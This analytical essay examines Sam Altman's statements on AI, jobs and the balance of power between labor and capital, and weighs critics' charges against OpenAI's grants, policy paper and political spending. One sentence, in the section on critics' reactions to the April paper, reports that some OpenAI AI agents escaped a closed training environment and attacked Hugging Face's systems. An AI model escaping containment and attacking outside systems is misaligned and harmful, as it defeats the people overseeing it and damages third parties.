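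Altman returned to the subject of power on December 6, on a podcast of the venture capital firm a16z. By then his main subject was control of AI. The Newsweek report *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Tom Sanders, 2026) quotes him describing himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reluctantly concluded that society needs limits on how fast AI improves itself and how far it gets ahead of people.

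In an interview transcribed in Chinese in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman again expected AI to push prices down and thought GDP might fall while ordinary people lived much better. He wanted several leading AI companies to coexist, and considered access to compute and models more important than whether the models were open source. Taking his August complaint further, he said the industry had in effect offered people material plenty in return for their freedom and their say over the future, which sounded like an offer to become a "happy pet". He called that a mistake of direction as well as of communication.

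The objection applies to part of Altman's own 2021 plan, under which people who had lost their leverage as workers would live partly on a yearly payment. He argued then that owning shares would itself bring freedom and power. That depends on whether small shareholders can influence the companies they invest in, and most today have very little say.

The meaning of "balance of power" had also changed. In a second Chinese translation, by APPSO, Altman hopes for a society that runs on a roughly understandable balance of power, but the imbalances he mentions are between people and AI and within a company. Limits on how intelligent AI may become would not restore the balance between labor and capital, because a machine no more intelligent than an average office worker could still outcompete her if it cost a few dollars a day and ran around the clock.

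### Whether May took back March

Altman's statements are more consistent when claims about the number of jobs are considered separately from claims about power, but they look erratic when journalists treat them all as forecasts about jobs.

| | Number and kind of jobs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | People will discover new jobs, as they always have | It will shift from labor to capital |
| February 2025 | People will find new ways to be useful, perhaps unlike today's jobs | The balance could easily get "messed up" |
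| June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs will go away, and people will find new things to do | No person, company or country should control too much AI |
| March 2026 | No long-term doom, but a painful few years | The balance changes if people can't outwork a GPU |
| May 2026 | No "jobs apocalypse" | Citizens should own part of what AI creates |
| August 2026 | A boom in small businesses | People should gain power and freedom |
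| December 2026 | Retraining is hard, but AI is easy to learn | No single model, company or person should hold too much |

The May entry on power comes from an interview Altman gave The Atlantic that month. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he said fixed cash payments alone could not handle the changes AI would bring, and that he argued for public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". Both proposals suggest he was still worried about the balance between labor and capital.

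In Sydney in May, Altman corrected a forecast of how many entry-level jobs would be gone by 2026. He had made no such forecast at the summit in March, so he was not withdrawing what he said there. A worker can keep her job and still lose leverage, as in the bargaining example, and Azar and colleagues found that pattern in American data.

The two claims do affect each other, though. Plentiful jobs give workers better alternatives to their current job. And if Altman is right about the "human part", a GPU cannot outwork a person in some jobs because customers are paying for the person. His reasoning in May therefore narrows the March remark to jobs where nobody cares who does the work, which still includes a great many jobs.

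### Reasons for the change of emphasis

The simplest explanation for Altman's softer tone is that the evidence changed his mind. He had expected heavy job losses among office workers, but by May the figures did not show them. His optimism was not new in 2026, since he has predicted new jobs in almost every statement since 2021. The questions also differed, as Ogunlesi asked about society's largest problems and the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, asked about jobs.

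Another possible explanation is financial. A company planning to go public would rather not have voters and regulators blame it for mass unemployment. Reuters reported, alongside the Sydney remarks, that OpenAI was preparing to file confidentially for a share sale that could value it at $1 trillion. Two weeks later, Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported that it had filed.

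But a share sale also gives OpenAI a reason to say the opposite, that AI can replace labor. Employers in the United States spend about $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits, and investors will value OpenAI more highly if they believe its products can do much of the work this money pays for. The company gains most by telling investors that AI can replace labor and telling the public that it won't. Altman's statements only partly fit this pattern. He gave his warning about labor and capital in front of investors, and he gave his reassurance in Sydney at an event run by a bank that had announced it was replacing some jobs with AI.

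Rivalry with Anthropic probably mattered as well, since sounding hopeful set Altman's company apart from its closest competitor. Many took his remark about companies that "advocate or talk about" a jobs apocalypse to mean Anthropic. That same week, Axios reported, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labor "at very large scale".

Some of the change was openly about presentation. At the summit Altman had called AI's unpopularity a headwind, and in August he told the whole industry to describe its products differently. His call in December for limits on AI is harder to explain as salesmanship, because limits could slow OpenAI's business when it wants to sell shares, though shared limits would also hold back its rivals.

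Self-interest better explains what happened to his remedies than what happened to his forecasts. In early 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, the full tax in his 2021 plan would have cost its shareholders about $0.7 billion a year. At a valuation of $852 billion, it would cost them $21 billion a year. The 5% stake he has offered the government would be a one-time transfer equal to two years of that tax.

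## The charge that he admits the problem and does nothing

In a short Futurism article published on March 15, 2026, four days after the summit, Wilkins argues that Altman admits AI weakens workers but describes this as something happening to capitalism, not something his company is doing. If the change is inevitable, the argument goes, nobody can hold him responsible for it, so he gets credit for candor without owing workers anything.

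Wilkins calls the remark "a clever bit of AI-washing", which stretches the term. Managers who falsely blame AI for layoffs avoid responsibility for their own decision, and Wilkins thinks Altman does something similar on a larger scale. He adds that it makes no difference whether Altman was being tactical or sincere, which is sensible because outsiders can only check what OpenAI has done. Wilkins's evidence is that OpenAI doesn't support sectoral bargaining, doesn't campaign for a lower cost of living and has no workers' representatives in its governance. He concludes that Altman's concern is "purely cosmetic".

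Wilkins's claim about inevitability is the weakest step in his argument. Altman said the balance changes "if" people can't outwork a GPU, and a few minutes earlier he said society should set the rules for AI. Someone who thought the outcome was inevitable would have little reason to want rules. But Wilkins doesn't need this step, because a person who does nothing about a harm he thinks is avoidable deserves more blame than one who thinks it is inevitable. Wilkins's case depends mostly on OpenAI's record.

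### What would count as acting

A fair standard for action would require more than a speech but less than closing OpenAI. Each step should be judged by whether it requires OpenAI to give anything up, whether it is binding, whether it is within Altman's power, and whether it gives workers more power or only more income.

A gesture that requires no sacrifice reveals little about a company's priorities, and a company can drop a nonbinding promise when its priorities change. For example, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* that the team got 1% to 2%, on aging hardware, before Altman oversaw its closure. Asking what is within Altman's power avoids blaming him for things only Congress can do. The question about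 power and income comes from his own remark, which was about a balance of power rather than pay.

Companies can pass this test. In December 2023 Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder, made an agreement with the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, that included staying neutral when its employees try to organize. Microsoft gave up some control over its workforce and workers gained power, without any new law. OpenAI could make the same agreement.

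| Step | Cost | Binding? | Within Altman's power? | Power or income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades agreement, March 11 | $1.5 million over five years | Sets no wages or number of jobs | Yes | Power, for construction workers |
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge, March 24 | $1 billion, paid by the foundation | No | Partly, as one of its directors | Mostly neither |
| Policy paper, April 6 | Small research grants | No | Most ideas need legislation | Both, on paper |
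| Offer of shares | Up to $42.6 billion | Not without a deal | Needs the board and the government | Income, about $5 a person each year |

The building trades agreement is stronger evidence against the charge than its size suggests, because it supports unions directly. The labor agreement for the Michigan data center followed within six weeks, and such agreements usually set terms for every contractor on a site. But OpenAI still needs these workers, and Altman's remark was about people who are losing the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

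### The foundation's billion dollars

The largest completed step came nine days after Wilkins's article. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported for the Associated Press that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI would grant $1 billion over the next year to support health research and address some of AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. In October 2025, the foundation had already committed $25 billion to similar causes without saying when it would spend the money, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

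Until then the nonprofit had been a small donor. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million. That was about $1 for every $4,000 of the $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares that it held at the end of the year.

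The foundation has given much more since. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the same New York Times story, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. If approvals count, it reached its target almost four months early, although nothing in the pledge required it to.

A billion dollars is still only 0.6% of the foundation's assets. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which here would be roughly $8.4 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation qualifies as a public charity. The foundation may also find it hard to turn shares into cash before OpenAI goes public.

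Workers were due only part of the money. On May 27, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, announced an initial $250 million for the foundation's work on the economy. This would fund better measurement and forecasting of AI's effects, near-term help for workers and communities, and research on sharing the gains, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*. The $250 million comes to about $1.50 for each American worker. The totals reported in December don't separate the economic work from medical research.

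Jobs have also become less prominent in the foundation's plans. In March the OpenAI Foundation listed "jobs and economic impact" among the areas the $1 billion would cover. In August it described the same goal in a recruiting post but named only AI resilience, life sciences and civil society. In October its home page listed those three as its priority programs. The foundation may have reorganized, since Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the May announcement, also heads AI resilience. But work on the economy has no program of its own.

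Other grants have less to do with Altman's worry about power. *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism. In November OpenAI itself gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British charity, to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people, or £40 each if it reaches them all. Training can strengthen a worker's position if other employers want the skill, but £40 pays for little training.

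### How critics received the April paper

OpenAI's policy paper of April 6 did address workers' power by proposing to give workers formal input into how employers use AI. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that its ideas were enormous political changes that would not happen by themselves. Read that way, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that grand plans for later distract from the lack of rules now. Goldman (2026) reported his comment, along with several milder ones, in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

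Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the ideas in Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 and had handwritten notes to prove it. She thought the ideas were fine but nobody had built the mechanisms to carry them out. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but still thought the paper deserved serious attention. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, considered it "a real improvement" on the company's earlier documents and liked its suggestions about audits and incident reports.

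Salvaggio was harsher, calling the paper a "policymercial", or "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals." His best evidence is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers and created a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill and, he writes, lobbied Governor Newsom to veto it, which Newsom did. Less than two years later, the company itself proposed audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. Salvaggio concedes that OpenAI may have objected to the details, or to a single state making such rules.

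He also noticed that OpenAI asked for structured ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave, which it could set up "tomorrow" without any government's help. OpenAI also doesn't need a law to give its own employees the formal say it recommends for employees elsewhere.

The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, was more welcoming. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* assumes that OpenAI was acting partly in its own interest, but finds "a solid foundation of redistributive ideas" in OpenAI's paper and urges lawmakers to hold the company to them. Its main reservation is about the proposal for temporary help for workers in particular industries. Searchlight thinks similar limits in the old program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade kept many workers from getting help.

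Searchlight's approach makes some use of a nonbinding paper, because a company that has publicly endorsed an idea will find it embarrassing to lobby against it. That pressure has limits, since OpenAI had endorsed a public wealth fund in April, yet Altman was unenthusiastic when Senator Sanders proposed a large one in June. OpenAI did act on safety after some of its AI agents escaped from a closed training environment in the summer and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It asked Newsom to strengthen California's AI safety law, SB 53, with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company's restructuring. The accident probably contributed more to that request than the April paper did.

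### What OpenAI and its leaders spend on politics

Leicht suggested that the industry put its lobbyists and political money behind ideas like those in the paper. Public records show how much lobbying and political spending it could redirect.

OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a company record, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic spent more in both quarters, $1.6 million and then $1.97 million. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes OpenAI's first-quarter spending as an effort "to stymie regulation". The filings alone can't establish that. Companies submit them on a standard form, as in OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for late 2025, where they have to list the subjects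 they lobbied on but not which side they took.

Much more money has gone into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with $100 million in funding. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates.) Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support politicians friendly to AI in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

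Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to the group's federal filing, cited by NOTUS. The group had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, so the couple had provided about a third of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links the donations to Silicon Valley's fight against state AI rules. The group still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to two affiliated groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

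The Brockmans gave their own money, and neither OpenAI nor Altman appears among the tracker's top donors. But the group still has close ties to OpenAI. Goldman writes that Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who announced the money for the building trades, is considered a force behind the group. Lehane also heads OpenAI's global affairs team, which wrote the April paper.

One of the group's targets was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency. Bores also proposed an "AI dividend" to be paid to people if AI displaced many workers. Leading the Future opposed him mainly over the safety law, but money from OpenAI's president still helped fund the opposition to one of the few candidates with a plan for the problem Altman had described. Calvin hoped the April paper meant that OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians" who promote policies it now endorses. He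 has also accused the company of trying to intimidate critics during the debate over SB 53, in part by implying that Elon Musk secretly funded Encode.

These fights were about safety and transparency, not wages or unions, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI works against labor. The political money is also no larger than the money for workers. The Brockmans' $25 million is about 17 times what OpenAI promised the building trades, but a tenth of what the foundation set aside for its work on the economy. The spending is more relevant to Altman's best defense, that it is not his place to settle such questions.

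### Leaving it to the democratic process

Altman gave that defense at the summit, about five minutes before he said that nobody knows what to do. He argued that society, not a handful of companies, should set the rules for AI. He was answering Ogunlesi's question about democratic and autocratic AI, but the argument also applies to workers. According to Rev, he thought the internet had raised the same problem and that society had not got all of it right. He also didn't want "companies or a government to impose a particular will" on how people use AI.

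On this view, a chief executive who designed a new settlement between labor and capital by himself would be doing what critics of the technology industry fear. The argument holds that Altman shows proper restraint by describing the problem, offering ideas and waiting for voters instead of presenting a plan. This is a good argument against anyone who wants OpenAI to decide how the country shares its income.

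Wilkins instead asked OpenAI to support sectoral bargaining and lower living costs. Supporting a policy is part of the democratic process, in which Altman himself wants companies to have "a real voice." OpenAI could address Wilkins's third complaint, about its governance, without any public decision.

The defense would be stronger if OpenAI's leaders stayed out of elections. Brockman has every right to support candidates he agrees with, but a couple who give $25 million have far more influence than a union member who gives $25. OpenAI also "backed and collaborated" with the White House on the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, according to the Revolving Door Project. The order set up a voluntary framework, so it does little to provide the binding rules Altman said society should agree on. Having helped with that order, OpenAI could also help write a bill on wage insurance.

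### Whether one company could change anything

Another defense is that restraint by one company would achieve little. If OpenAI stopped selling AI that replaces workers, employers would buy it from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company. Altman came close to making this argument when he told the summit that the ideas behind AI would soon be as widely understood as those behind the transistor.

The earlier bargaining example supports him. A worker whose outside option is $20 earns $25 when a machine can do her job for $30. If OpenAI raised its price to $40 out of concern for her and a rival still charged $30, her employer would switch to the rival and she would still earn $25. If a tax, for instance, forced every company to charge $40, she would earn $30.

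One company can't protect her by holding back, but the defense leaves out that it can press for a rule that applies to its rivals too and so wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. Sectoral bargaining would work the same way. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have covered all large companies, so he understood the point then. Nothing on Wilkins's list would require OpenAI to slow down or charge more.

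*The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho*, the socialist magazine Jacobin's response to a New Yorker profile of Altman, reaches a similar view of the industry from the other side. It argues that AI companies will demand scale and speed at the public's expense whoever leads them. If so, replacing Altman would change little, and critics spend too much effort on his character. But this is a reason for binding rules, and leaders who help write them are still responsible for what they ask for.

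### What held in March and what holds in December

| Wilkins's point | On March 15 | In early December |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero commitment" to workers' welfare | Exaggerated | Wrong |
| No support for sectoral bargaining | Right | Right |
| No advocacy for lower living costs | Partly right | Weaker |
| No workers in OpenAI's governance | Right | Right |
| No plan to act | Mostly right | Partly right |

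"Zero" was already too strong in March. OpenAI had agreements with construction unions and a teachers' union, so "very little" would have been accurate. Since then the foundation has committed $250 million to its work on the economy, which is small for a charity of its size but still a commitment.

The charge that Altman had no plan also needs correcting. He published a detailed one in 2021, though by March 2026 he had stopped promoting its tax rates and payments. OpenAI has since produced 20 proposals and offered shares to the government, but the proposals are not binding and the government has not received any shares.

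Nothing has changed on sectoral bargaining. The formal input that OpenAI recommended in April would let workers advise their own employer but not negotiate for an industry.

The complaint about living costs was always the weakest, since Altman's main promise is that AI will make things cheaper. Wilkins could fairly answer that cheap intelligence doesn't help people pay their rent. The April paper added proposals on energy, and their value depends on who pays. Searchlight welcomed them as support for using the data center boom to modernize the power grid. Salvaggio thought OpenAI was asking governments to pay for infrastructure that the company itself needs.

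The complaint about governance has held up best. In 2025 OpenAI set up a temporary commission to advise its nonprofit, with the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta among its members, but the advice was nonbinding. The foundation's board has since added three members, none of whom represents workers. In July it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also joined the company's board. In September it added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sits only on the foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that an agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation a year to appoint one director who was not also on the company's board, and that it did so about six weeks before the deadline.

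Few large American companies have workers on their boards, so Wilkins was holding OpenAI to an unusual standard. OpenAI's employees have influenced its governance without a seat, though. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. OpenAI could not have replaced them, so he was chief executive again within days.
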